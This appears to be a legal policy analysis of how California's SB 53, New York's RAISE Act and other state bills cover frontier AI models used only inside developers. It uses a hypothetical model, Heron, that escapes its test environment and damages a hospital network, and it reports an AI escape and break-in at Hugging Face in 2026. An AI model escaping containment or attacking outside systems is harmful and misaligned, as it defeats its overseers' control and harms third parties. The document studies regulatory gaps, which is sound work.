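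Even an attentive official would have to rely on the developer's account, because the act gives the office no right to test a model, read its logs, interview staff or demand the assessment behind a summary. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law that empowers government bodies to check companies' claims. That description seems generous for internal models. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The attorney general can subpoena documents in an investigation, but first needs a reason to open one.

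### A checkpoint below the threshold

Under the act, a *frontier model* is a foundation model that "was trained using" more than 10^26 computing operations. A *frontier developer* is a person who has trained or "initiated the training" of such a model and has used or "intends to use" that much computing power. A company that has begun training can therefore qualify as a frontier developer based on the computing power it intends to use, but the definition of a frontier model doesn't mention intention.

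Suppose a company plans a training run of 3×10^26 operations, spread evenly over 120 days. A checkpoint saved on day 30 has used 0.75×10^26 operations. The company has been a frontier developer since day 1, but on a narrow reading the checkpoint is not yet a frontier model. If staff start using it to write code, the company could argue that it has no internal use of a frontier model to assess.

| File that staff use | Operations used to train it | Frontier model on the narrow reading? |
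|---|---|---|
| Day 30 checkpoint | 0.75×10^26 | No |
| Day 30 checkpoint after 0.2×10^26 of further training | 0.95×10^26 | No |
| Day 30 checkpoint after 0.3×10^26 of further training | 1.05×10^26 | Yes |
| Day 41 checkpoint | 1.025×10^26 | Yes |
| Finished model, day 120 | 3×10^26 | Yes |

The rows with further training reflect a rule that adds the computing used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original total. The company therefore can't avoid the threshold by ending the original training run early and continuing with those methods. But a checkpoint that is below the threshold and gets no more training stays below it, however long staff use it.

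The opposite reading relies on the definition of a frontier developer. A person can "initiate" the training of a frontier model only if the model being trained already counts as one or will by the end. On this view, the day 30 checkpoint is an early state of a frontier model. The definition of catastrophic risk supports this reading because it includes a model's "development," which suggests that the act covers risks that arise before training ends. Courts must also construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes.

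The narrow reading still seems somewhat stronger for a checkpoint that staff use as a separate tool. "Was trained" is in the past tense, and the drafters included "intends to use" in one definition but not the next. Committee staff also listed the exclusion of foundation models below the computing threshold among the late changes. The opposite reading is more persuasive when the company is managing the training run itself, such as when deciding how to secure the weights of a model whose training will pass 10^26 operations in ten days.

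How much this matters depends on what a model trained with 0.75×10^26 operations can do. An early checkpoint will usually be weaker than the finished model. But developers keep getting more capability from the same computing power, so a future checkpoint below the threshold could be more dangerous than some older models above it. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk.

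### Employees as a source of information

With no inspectors, the state may learn most about internal models from the people who work on them. The act's whistleblower rules, in the state's Labor Code, cover more models than the rest of the act. The text in GovBuddy uses the term "foundation model," which has no computing threshold. An employee who thinks the day 30 checkpoint poses a catastrophic danger can therefore report it without first working out whether it is a frontier model.

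A developer may not punish a *covered employee* for such a report or use a contract to prevent one. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

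SB 53's whistleblower protections cover few employees. A covered employee is one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." That probably includes an engineer who maintains Heron's monitoring system but not one who writes training code with Heron all day, even though the latter may be the first to notice odd behavior. Wiener removed contractors from these protections before the final vote.

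Other employees can rely on an older California law that protects people who report suspected legal violations. This law helps if the company has ignored its own framework, but it may not help an engineer who thinks Heron is dangerous even though the company has followed the framework.

The new protection covers only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to the Office of Emergency Services, although that office receives the internal-use summaries and an employee might be the only person able to tell it that a summary is misleading. ARI expects enforcement to depend on media reports, but the protection does not cover disclosures to journalists either, so employees who supply those reports would have to find protection elsewhere.

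Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation, and share disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. The board could learn of a problem with an internal model this way, but the process doesn't notify the state.

### No shield from lawsuits

SB 53 does not protect a developer from the hospital's claim. Its duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law." A company that wrote a careful framework, followed it and sent every summary on time could still lose a negligence suit over Heron's escape. It could offer its compliance as evidence of care, but the act gives that evidence no special weight.

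The hospital cannot seek a penalty under the act, because only the attorney general can, but it could probably use the company's published framework as evidence. If the company had promised to isolate test environments and had not done so, a jury might treat the broken promise as a sign of carelessness. A detailed framework can therefore increase a developer's legal risk, which gives the company another reason to write a vague one.

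One of the two clauses that come closest to a safe harbor covers misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Such a statement does not violate the act if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. For example, if a developer tells the public that its model cannot escape its test environment, after competent tests found no way out, it should not face a penalty for that statement if the model later escapes. But the developer could still be liable for the escape, because the exception covers only the statement.

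The other clause is the deemed-compliance rule, which lets a developer follow a federal incident-reporting standard that the state has accepted. It covers only section 22757.13, on incident reports. The developer must first declare that it intends to use the federal standard, and failing to meet that standard then violates California law.

This rule leaves section 22757.12 in place, which requires the framework, the transparency report and the internal-use summaries. A developer that reports Heron's escape to a federal agency would still have to send California its summary. The state can't remove that duty by designating a federal rule, but Congress could by preempting the act. The act also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. That could matter for a model that a company runs for a federal agency under secrecy terms.

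### The first year

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal where developers can submit incident reports and internal-use summaries, and where members of the public can report incidents. The page has no figures on filings. The office's first annual report on incidents is due by January 1, 2027, but it does not have to include how many developers sent summaries or chose their own schedules for sending them.

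Some companies have disclosed more than the act requires. Anthropic's 24-hour review before staff could use Mythos Preview widely is the kind of step item 4 is meant to cover. Anthropic also publicly described its unreleased "Model 2", which SB 53 would have let it describe only to the state. Another company could comply with the law without telling the public that such a model exists.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) relays Politico's report that the event fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI disclosed it anyway. In August the company, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to frontier models in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. Its proposed definition of a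 serious incident was fairly narrow, covering conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise confidential information.

Constantin reports that OpenAI was also rewriting its safety rules. If the changes materially modify its framework under SB 53, OpenAI must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public would then learn how the company plans to treat internal models, though not necessarily which models it has.

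California's attorney general opened a formal investigation of the break-in in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued in November, and the suit also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). If the accusation is true, even a subpoena may be a slow way to learn about an internal model.

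By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the act's definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." It must consider whether a company can tell before training begins that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Both points are relevant to the checkpoint problem, but the department's assignment doesn't include "deploy," "critical safety incident" or the meaning of "extensively." The legislature would have to enact any change, because Wiener removed an earlier provision that let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the act covers.

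Newsom started a broader review with *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), signed on September 18. The order required the Government Operations Agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, eight months before SB 813's deadline. It also called for advice on placing IVOs inside large developers' labs, having IVOs verify the risk assessments that companies file, and adding more loss-of-control events to the definition of a critical safety incident.

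The agency responded in November by recommending that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment," according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It also recommended wider incident reporting and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. If the new law applied to the company rather than to each finished model, testing during training would cover the day 30 checkpoint under either reading of "frontier model."

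## New York's RAISE Act: how the definition of deployment changed

Under California's SB 53, a company that only uses its own model has not deployed it. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would usually have counted such use as deployment. Gov. Kathy Hochul signed that bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and she signed the rewrite on March 27, 2026. The amended version takes effect on January 1, 2027, and most of it follows SB 53.

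New York governors often negotiate changes to a bill before signing it. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) explains that the governor signs the bill as passed and legislators then enact the agreed changes, called chapter amendments. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act therefore has two signed texts. The first was due to take effect 90 days after Hochul signed it on December 19, so it seems to have been in force for about a week before the amendment postponed it.

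### When use counted as deployment

The first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined "deploy" as "to use a frontier model" or to make one foreseeably available to third parties. The definition excluded training or developing the model, evaluating it or other frontier models, and complying with the law, so any other use by the company's own staff counted as deployment.

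Before deploying a model, a large developer had to publish a safety and security protocol, put appropriate safeguards in place, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. For Heron, the deadline would have been January 1, when staff start using the model.

The first text also banned some internal use. It barred a large developer from any deployment that "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm." *Critical harm* meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, that the developer's use, storage or release of a model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to come through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model acting, with no meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The attorney general could seek a penalty and a court order, which could have required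 a company to stop running a model it used only internally.

The ban covered using a model as well as releasing it, and it did not leave the decision to the developer, since a court could have found the risk unreasonable even if the company disagreed. Accounts of the bill tended to miss this. MultiState described a ban on releasing a model that the developer determined to be too risky. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) also referred to "releasing unsafe models."

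The ban would have been hard to enforce inside a company. State officials could ask for a nearly unredacted copy of the protocol, but they had no right to inspect a model and received no routine reports about internal use. They would probably have learned of a dangerous internal model only from an incident report or an employee.

### Ordinary software, a successor model and a test

Suppose a company has a frontier model, A, and is building another, B. Under the first version of the act, whether the company's use of A counted as deployment depended on the purpose of that use.

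| What A is doing | Deployment under the first text? |
|---|---|
| Writing the company's billing software | Yes |
| Writing training code for B | Probably |
| Writing code for its own next round of training | Probably not |
| Grading B in a safety test | No |
| Undergoing a safety test itself | No |

The billing software is the simplest case, because staff are using A and no exception applies.

The wording matters most when a developer uses model A to help build model B. One exception covered "training or developing the frontier model," which most naturally means the model in use, A. The next covered "evaluating the frontier model or other frontier models." Because the drafters mentioned other models in the second exception but not the first, a court would probably have concluded that using A to help build B counted as deploying A. The ban would then have applied to Heron's main internal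 uses, writing training code and generating data for its successor.

A company could have tried to avoid this result by calling B a new version of A. If B started from A's weights, the company could have said that it was still developing A. It could also have described some training as evaluation, for example when A graded B's answers in reinforcement learning and the company used the grades to train B. A court would probably have treated the grading as training, but the text did not settle the question.

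An earlier draft from March 2025, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), excused only what was "reasonably necessary" for training, evaluation and the other listed purposes. The sponsors had removed those words by June. If the words had stayed in, a company running thousands of copies of A as a "test" might have had to show that the test needed that many.

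Testing A was not deployment, so the ban would not have applied if A escaped during a test. The reporting duty would have applied, because it did not depend on deployment. A developer had to report certain events within 72 hours if they gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. These events included autonomous behavior that no user had requested and critical failures of technical controls. The duty did not require that anyone be hurt, so the developer would probably have had to report it if Heron escaped in March and disrupted a hospital's network without harming any patients.

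### What the amendment took away and added

The amended text, S8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), adopts California's definition of "deploy." None of the five uses in the table is deployment under that definition, because A never reaches a third party.

| | Signed December 2025 | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
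| Dangerous internal use | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Developer explains how it handles the risk |
| Routine reports on internal use | None | Summary every three months |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, on evidence of increased risk | Within 72 hours, in most cases only after actual harm |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

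Court orders no longer appear in the enforcement clause. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a company fails to file a required report or doesn't follow its framework, but would have to rely on another statute to stop the company from using a model.

The quarterly summaries are a gain, since the first text had nothing like them. They resemble California's, with two improvements. A developer that wants a different schedule needs the state's agreement, whereas in California it only has to give notice. New York's regulator may also pass the summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

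When outsiders don't know a model exists, a regular report may be more useful than a ban that nobody can check. But New York kept California's phrase "any assessment," so a developer that does few assessments has little to summarize. New York could have kept the ban and added the summaries.

The amendment also removed *distilled* models, which are smaller models trained on a larger model's outputs to reach similar abilities. Under the first text, a model distilled from a frontier model was also a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. Lapowsky reports in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that the clause was meant to reach companies such as China's DeepSeek.

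The clause would also have mattered inside American companies. Suppose Heron's developer distills it into Heron Mini, using 5×10^24 operations at a cost of $7 million, and gives staff only the smaller model because it is cheaper to run. Heron Mini is a frontier model under the first text. The amended text still covers Heron, but Heron Mini has only a twentieth of the computing needed to qualify, so the company can leave staff use of it out of the summaries.

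### Why Hochul wanted the changes

In her approval memo, Hochul said the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). This is a fair criticism of the ban because the text did not define an unreasonable risk. A company would have had to judge the risk of its internal work and would have faced a possible $10 million penalty if it judged wrongly. Tech:NYC (2025), the city's technology trade group, welcomed the closer match with California because it would reduce "patchwork policy."

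Neither reason is specific to internal use. According to City & State, Hochul opened negotiations with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53. The narrower definition of "deploy" may have been copied with the rest of that text, without anyone deciding to exempt internal use from the ban.

Lapowsky's anonymous sources objected that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and that Hochul's proposal would turn it into a ceiling. Without the ban, a company whose model failed its safety tests could release it anyway. They also thought copying California added little, because the same large developers already had to comply there. Replacing computing costs with revenue also gave the bill the same weakness as California's revenue test. One source suspected that a super PAC's attack ad against the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, had scared Hochul. Hochul's spokesperson said campaign donations do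 not affect government decisions.

The sponsors won some points back. They kept the 72-hour deadline, which Hochul had wanted to extend to 15 days, and secured a new oversight office and a requirement that developers describe "in detail" how they handle each risk. Bores said the result proved that SB 53 was "merely a first step."

### The audit that never became law

Published accounts differ on when New York dropped its requirement for a yearly independent audit. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes the change to the March 2026 amendment. In July 2025, Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) still listed the audit among the bill's requirements.

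The bill's versions show that both are wrong. The audit clause is in the March 2025 bill and in the Senate's version 6953-A, but not in 6953-B, which both houses passed and Hochul signed. Open States, a site that tracks legislation, dates 6953-A to June 3 and 6953-B to June 9, so the sponsors dropped the audit between those dates, before the bill passed on June 12. Cooley probably compared the amended act with an earlier version, because it also describes whistleblower protections in the "original law" that appear in 6953-A but not in 6953-B.

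The audit would have covered internal use under the use-based definition, because the auditor had to check compliance with the whole section that contained the ban. The developer had to give the auditor unredacted materials. Opponents disliked the burden, and MultiState reports concerns about cost and effectiveness. *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a letter published by the R Street Institute, lists the audits among its objections. Bores' office defended the removal of the whistleblower section by saying that existing labor law covered most of the same conduct.

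In May 2026, Sen. Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor, tried to bring back outside checks. His bill, S10373 (New York State Senate, 2026), would require a yearly check of whether a large developer follows its framework. The outside verifier would see everything the developer had sent to the state, including the summaries on internal use, and the oversight office would decide by July 2028 how much more access the verifier should have.

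### A model never offered in New York

The amended act covers a frontier model only if it is "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine summarizes the act as covering developers "who make their models available in New York." If that were right, the act would not cover an internal model until its release.

The text doesn't support that summary. The clause covers developing or operating a model as well as deploying it, which means making it available to others. A model never offered to anyone in New York is therefore covered if the company develops or operates even part of it there. Heron would be covered in January if engineers in a Manhattan office helped train it, or if it ran in a data center upstate. Later in the same article, the firm's account of the registration rule correctly refers to "developing, deploying, or operating" a model.

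But the act doesn't cover Heron if the company develops and runs it entirely in California and offers it to nobody in New York. This is true even if the company sells other models in New York, because the clause applies to models rather than companies. A company could therefore keep its most sensitive internal work outside the act by doing it in another state. The act is harder to apply when an employee in Brooklyn gives Heron instructions over the internet while it runs on servers in California. Heron's work affects a New York office, but a court might say that Heron operates only where the servers are.

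MultiState thought in 2025 that the word "operating" would create "a de facto national standard." That is plausible for products, which companies are unlikely to withhold from New York, but less convincing for internal models, which a company can run outside the state.

### What the new office could demand

A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, administers the amended act. It is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). DIGIT made its first full-time hire in September 2026, when Governor Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch," according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). The office opened a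 registration portal on November 10, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

To register, a large developer files a disclosure statement. From January 1, 2027, it may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current statement, so the duty begins before the model is released or even used internally. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, major owners and three contacts, but it doesn't have to list the company's models.

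The office could probably require every company to list in its statement the frontier models its staff use. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office," and the developer must renew it whenever that information materially changes, so a new internal model could trigger a new filing. The office would then learn of Heron in January, without waiting for a quarterly summary that may not name it. A company might reply that the statement is meant for corporate details, since those are what the act itself lists, but the broader phrase seems to support the office's position.

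A second power comes from the clause on rulemaking. The office may adopt rules to implement the act and "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. "Consider" is an odd verb for a legal power. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reads it as permission to impose such requirements, which makes sense because an agency needs no permission to think about them. The office could plausibly require developers to:

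- send the full risk assessment behind each summary;
- report the date when staff begin using a new model;
- state how many copies run without supervision and what permissions they have.

It could also use its general power to define "extensively," the word that determines when a developer must review its safeguards before internal use.

Other demands would be much harder to justify. The clause concerns information that companies report or publish, and it does not mention officials running tests, examining weights or approving a model before staff use it. A compulsory kill switch would probably need new legislation for the same reason. New York's courts also enforce limits on what agencies can require. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health council's indoor smoking rules, partly because legislators had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on the issue.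 A company could make a similar argument against a rule that restored the ban on dangerous internal use, since legislators had just repealed it.

Penalties for failing to register are small. The office can charge $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid share of its running costs. For a company just above the revenue threshold, a full year of these daily charges is less than 0.1% of annual revenue. The attorney general might also seek up to $1 million by arguing that the statement is a document the company failed to transmit.

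### No protection in return

Neither version of the RAISE Act offers a safe harbor from lawsuits. Like SB 53, both preserve existing rights and remedies. A developer may argue that someone else caused the harm, but it could do so without the Act.

The hospital can't sue under the act, because both versions rule out private lawsuits over violations. It can still bring an ordinary negligence claim and cite the developer's conduct as evidence. Under the first text, it could have argued that the developer broke the law by using Heron at all, if that use created an unreasonable risk of a much larger disaster. Under the amended text, as under SB 53, it would have to look for a broken promise in the developer's framework, a misleading statement or a missing report.

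## Other bills that offer developers legal protection

SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose duties on developers without protecting them in court. Legislators outside California have proposed bills that would make a developer harder to sue if it voluntarily undergoes outside checks or publishes documents about its model. Ohio, Minnesota, Connecticut and Virginia considered approving private verifiers, the approach in California's SB 813. An Illinois bill and one in Congress would rely mainly on published documents.

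| Measure | Stage reached | What the developer gets | Could an unreleased model qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio HB 628 | House committee hearings, March 2026 | Presumption against liability | Yes |
| Minnesota SF 4636 | Introduced, March 2026 | Presumption against liability | Yes |
| Connecticut HB 5222, section 47 | Law; pilot starts October 2027 | Verification counts as evidence in some private suits | Probably |
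| Virginia SB 384 and HB 797 | Law, but only a study | Nothing | No scheme to join |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Back in the Assignments Committee, May 2026 | Immunity for very large disasters | By some routes |
| Federal RISE Act | Senate committee | Immunity for errors in professionals' work | In theory, with almost no effect |

### Models that nobody outside can buy

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, which Rep. Ty Mathews introduced in December 2025, defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system," as the 2025 versions of SB 813 did. A model need not be released or reach any computing threshold to meet this definition. The attorney general would license IVOs, which could verify any model that meets it. The bill defines a deployer the same way as SB 813's January 2026 text, so if staff in an Ohio office started using Heron on January 1, the company would become a deployer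 that day.

The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026) copies most of this text and makes the commissioner of commerce responsible for licensing. Both bills define a developer as someone who develops a model "that is deployed in this state," the phrase that caused trouble in California's May 2025 text. The phrase matters less here because neither presumption mentions developers. Each applies to suits over injury or property damage that a verified model caused, so the company wouldn't first have to prove that it had deployed Heron.

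A more practical obstacle is that Ohio's attorney general could license an IVO for a particular "market segment," and the presumption would then cover only models in that segment. An IVO licensed for medical software would be of little use for Heron, and it is hard to assign a model to a market when nobody can buy it. The developer would need an IVO licensed without that limit.

Connecticut's Department of Consumer Protection will run a pilot program from October 1, 2027, to March 31, 2031, with at most five IVOs. Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) refers throughout to "artificial intelligence models" without defining them, so it does not exclude unreleased ones. But each IVO must require participants to take part "in a manner that is transparent to the public." A company could perhaps comply by announcing that an IVO had verified an internal model,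 without describing the model, but a company that wanted to keep Heron's existence secret would probably not take part.

The pilot replaced an earlier version in another bill, SB 5. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026), the earlier pilot concerned compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, while the new one tests models against best practices for preventing harm. The new test suits internal models better because few state laws apply to them. UConn's *2026 Legislative Session Summary* (2026) still lists the pilot's earlier purpose, apparently by mistake.

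Connecticut's legislators did address internal risks in another bill from the same session. SB 5, now the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. Like SB 53, it covers risks from a model's "development, storage, use or deployment." The pilot doesn't include that language, so each IVO can decide whether to examine risks that arise before release.

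The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), by Sen. Angelia Williams Graves, originally used the same definitions as Ohio's bill and would have licensed IVOs through the state's information technology agency. It had no liability clause, so developers would have gained only a certificate. Legislators then reduced the bill to a study. Fathom (2026), the group that sponsored SB 813, reported that the bill passed by votes of 84–14 and 40–0 and that the governor signed it in April.

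The resulting law, the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*, gave the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science until November 1, 2026, to report on whether an IVO system was feasible. The commission had to consider the risks of models "deployed in the Commonwealth," but the drafters had dropped the definition of a deployer along with the licensing scheme. The commission could count a model as deployed if a company runs it only for its own staff in Virginia, though the law does not require it to.

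### The hospital's claim against a verified model

Suppose an IVO licensed in Ohio verifies Heron in February. In March, Heron escapes its test environment and damages an Ohio hospital's network, and the hospital sues. Under HB 628, the court would begin with a presumption against liability. California's May 2025 presumption was weaker because it covered only reasonable care and the plaintiff could overcome it with contrary evidence.

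In Ohio the hospital would need "clear and convincing evidence" of two things. It would have to show that the company's misconduct was a proximate cause of the injury, and that the misconduct was of at least one of these kinds:

- intentional, willful or reckless misconduct;
- misleading the IVO to obtain verification;
- breaking commitments made to the IVO;
- failing to meet a condition of the verification;
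- withholding new risks, or other information the IVO required;
- failing to make a correction the IVO had ordered.

The list does not include ordinary carelessness. Suppose an engineer leaves a gap in the test network by mistake and Heron gets out through it. That may well be negligence, but the hospital would probably lose unless the company had promised the IVO that the network was isolated. What the hospital could prove would therefore depend largely on the IVO's paperwork. The hospital would have more grounds for a claim if the IVO had demanded detailed commitments about internal use than if it had accepted general assurances.

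Minnesota's bill has the same presumption but no list of misconduct and no special standard of proof, so courts would have to rely on the state's general rules about presumptions. The hospital would probably find the presumption easier to rebut in Minnesota. The bill would also require IVOs to keep all records of their assessments for ten years, whereas Ohio would require them to keep only the material behind their annual reports. For an internal model, an IVO's files might be the best evidence outside the company.

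Both presumptions apply only if the injury arose from a risk that the IVO was licensed to verify and did verify. A certificate for accurate medical advice wouldn't protect the company if Heron damaged a network. The company would need an IVO licensed to verify containment or cyberattack risks, and there might not be one.

Ohio's rules for IVOs could make such verifiers scarce. The attorney general must revoke an IVO's license if a model it verified causes material harm of the type the IVO exists to prevent, but may first let the IVO fix the problem. Minnesota has a similar rule. An IVO that could lose its license over one accident has good reason to certify safe, familiar products and avoid untested frontier models. Connecticut's commissioner has more discretion, and can withdraw approval because of such an accident only if the accident reflects a material deficiency in the IVO's methods.

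Connecticut also gives developers much less protection. A court may admit the verification only in a private suit over personal injury or property damage, and only on risks within its state-approved scope. The developer can't use it against the attorney general or a state agency. If the developer acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a required correction, the whole clause "shall not apply." Read literally, that exception would also lift the ban on using the verification against the state. The Office of Legislative Research takes it to mean that such a developer can't use the verification as evidence, which must be what the legislature intended.

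### What the verifier and the state would see

Like SB 813, these verifier bills give an IVO no legal right to inspect weights, logs or checkpoints, so access would depend on each IVO's own requirements. The Ohio and Minnesota bills would require an IVO to revoke verification if the company stopped cooperating with the IVO's monitoring.

An IVO's plan in those two states must also require companies to disclose risks they detected before verification. If the company sought a certificate for Heron in June, the IVO could learn about risks that staff had noticed since January. But the duty applies to the model the company submits, so the IVO might learn nothing about Heron's successor, even if Heron was already writing the successor's training code.

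Annual reports in both states would list every verified model and any additional risks the IVO had noticed outside the scope of its license. The states would publish redacted versions. An IVO could leave out trade secrets and competitively sensitive information, which might include the existence of an unreleased model. Ohio's text at least leaves that decision to the IVO, acting in good faith, rather than the developer. State officials still couldn't tell from the list which internal models a company had chosen not to submit.

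### Certifying a version, a product or a developer

A certificate can cover one version of a model, a product built around a model, or the developer itself. The choice matters most when the developer's staff change a model after verification.

| What the certificate covers | What the verifier examines | Does it cover a later version that only staff use? |
|---|---|---|
| A model version | One particular set of weights | No; the new weights need their own certificate |
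| A product | The model together with the safeguards and instructions that customers get | Not if staff use it without those safeguards |
| A developer | The company's testing, security and oversight | Yes, if the review includes internal use, though the verifier may never test that version |

Ohio's bill mixes these approaches. Its presumption requires that "the artificial intelligence model or artificial intelligence application in question" had a certificate when the injury happened. The IVO would also review the company's governance plans, whistleblower protections and staff training, and one provision refers to the good standing of "a verified entity." The presumption would still not cover a model that the IVO had never verified, even if the company had good practices overall.

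Suppose an IVO verifies the version of Heron that customers receive in July. In October, staff fine-tune it for research and remove its safeguards, and this version escapes. The company would argue that the escaped model is still Heron and still verified. HB 628 gives this argument some support because it provides for companies to disclose risks that result from fine-tuning a model after verification, which suggests that the certificate can remain valid after fine-tuning. The hospital would reply that the IVO had approved a model with safeguards, and that the October version was a different model.

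If the company won that argument, the hospital could still accuse it of hiding a material change from the IVO. The hospital would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the silence was a proximate cause of its injury, probably by showing that the IVO would have done something useful if it had known. The hospital's case would be even weaker if the company had reported the October version and the IVO had done nothing.

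Connecticut has the clearest rule on later changes. An IVO must have procedures for reassessing a verified model after a material change, including a change to its "training data, deployment context or intended use." Fine-tuning Heron on new data could qualify, as could moving it from answering customers' questions to running research without supervision. But each IVO would write its own procedures, and the act doesn't settle whether the old verification stays in effect during the reassessment.

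Certifying the developer, as Ball proposes, would avoid most arguments about which version of Heron a certificate covers. But if a company-wide certificate came with a presumption as strong as Ohio's, the company could use it in court to defend a dangerous internal model that no outsider had tested.

### Illinois: immunity tied to a release

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), Senate Bill 3444, would have replaced the verifier with documents the developer writes itself. Sen. Bill Cunningham introduced it in February 2026. Cutinello, in The Daily Line, describes it as an OpenAI initiative, and PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reports that critics considered it unusually permissive.

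The bill covers any model "trained using greater than 10^26 computational operations" or with a computing cost above $100 million. An unreleased model can meet either test. A developer would not be liable for *critical harms* as long as it didn't cause them intentionally or recklessly. The bill defines these harms much as the first RAISE Act text did, with a minimum of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage.

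Oddly, the developer may be immune from every claim if Heron's escape seriously injures 100 of the hospital's patients, but if it seriously injures 99 and property losses stay below $1 billion, they can all bring ordinary negligence claims.

To qualify, the developer must have published a safety protocol and followed it "prior to the release of the frontier model." It must also have published a transparency report "at the time of the frontier model's release." A developer can't meet the second condition for a model it never releases. Heron's developer could still qualify by releasing the model after it causes harm, because the bill doesn't require the report to exist before the harm. If Heron causes a disaster in March and the company releases it in July with the required report, the company could claim immunity at a trial the following year. This gives the company a legal reason to release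 Heron, although few companies would put a model on sale after such a disaster.

Under one of the bill's exceptions, a developer needs neither document if it doesn't reasonably foresee a material difference between the model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way. This would cover many small internal updates but probably not a version without safeguards.

A developer with a suitable protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, or by making an agreement with a federal agency. The agreement would have to give the agency access to "the developer's frontier models" for research and evaluation. Those words do not exclude unreleased models, and the agreement must let the government publish evaluation information only about models already released to the public. The drafters therefore seem to have expected agencies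 to see some models before the public did.

Under this bill, Heron's maker could gain immunity in March without any public report on Heron. In return, a federal agency might have examined the model, which is more than SB 53 provides. But the bill doesn't require the agency to test every internal model or the developer to announce new ones, so the agreement could be in place for months while staff used a model the agency didn't know about.

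Another clause treats a developer as compliant if it follows another state's "substantially similar" frontier model framework. A company might therefore use its compliance with California's SB 53, which gives no protection from lawsuits, to claim immunity in Illinois. SB 53 requires a large developer to write down how it handles risks from internal use. Illinois' own protocol, however, refers to "use and distribution" and expressly mentions unreleased models only in relation to keeping their weights secure.

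Illinois's SB 3444 returned to the Senate's Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Legislators went further with SB 315, which would require yearly outside audits (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*).

### The RISE Act: errors in professional work

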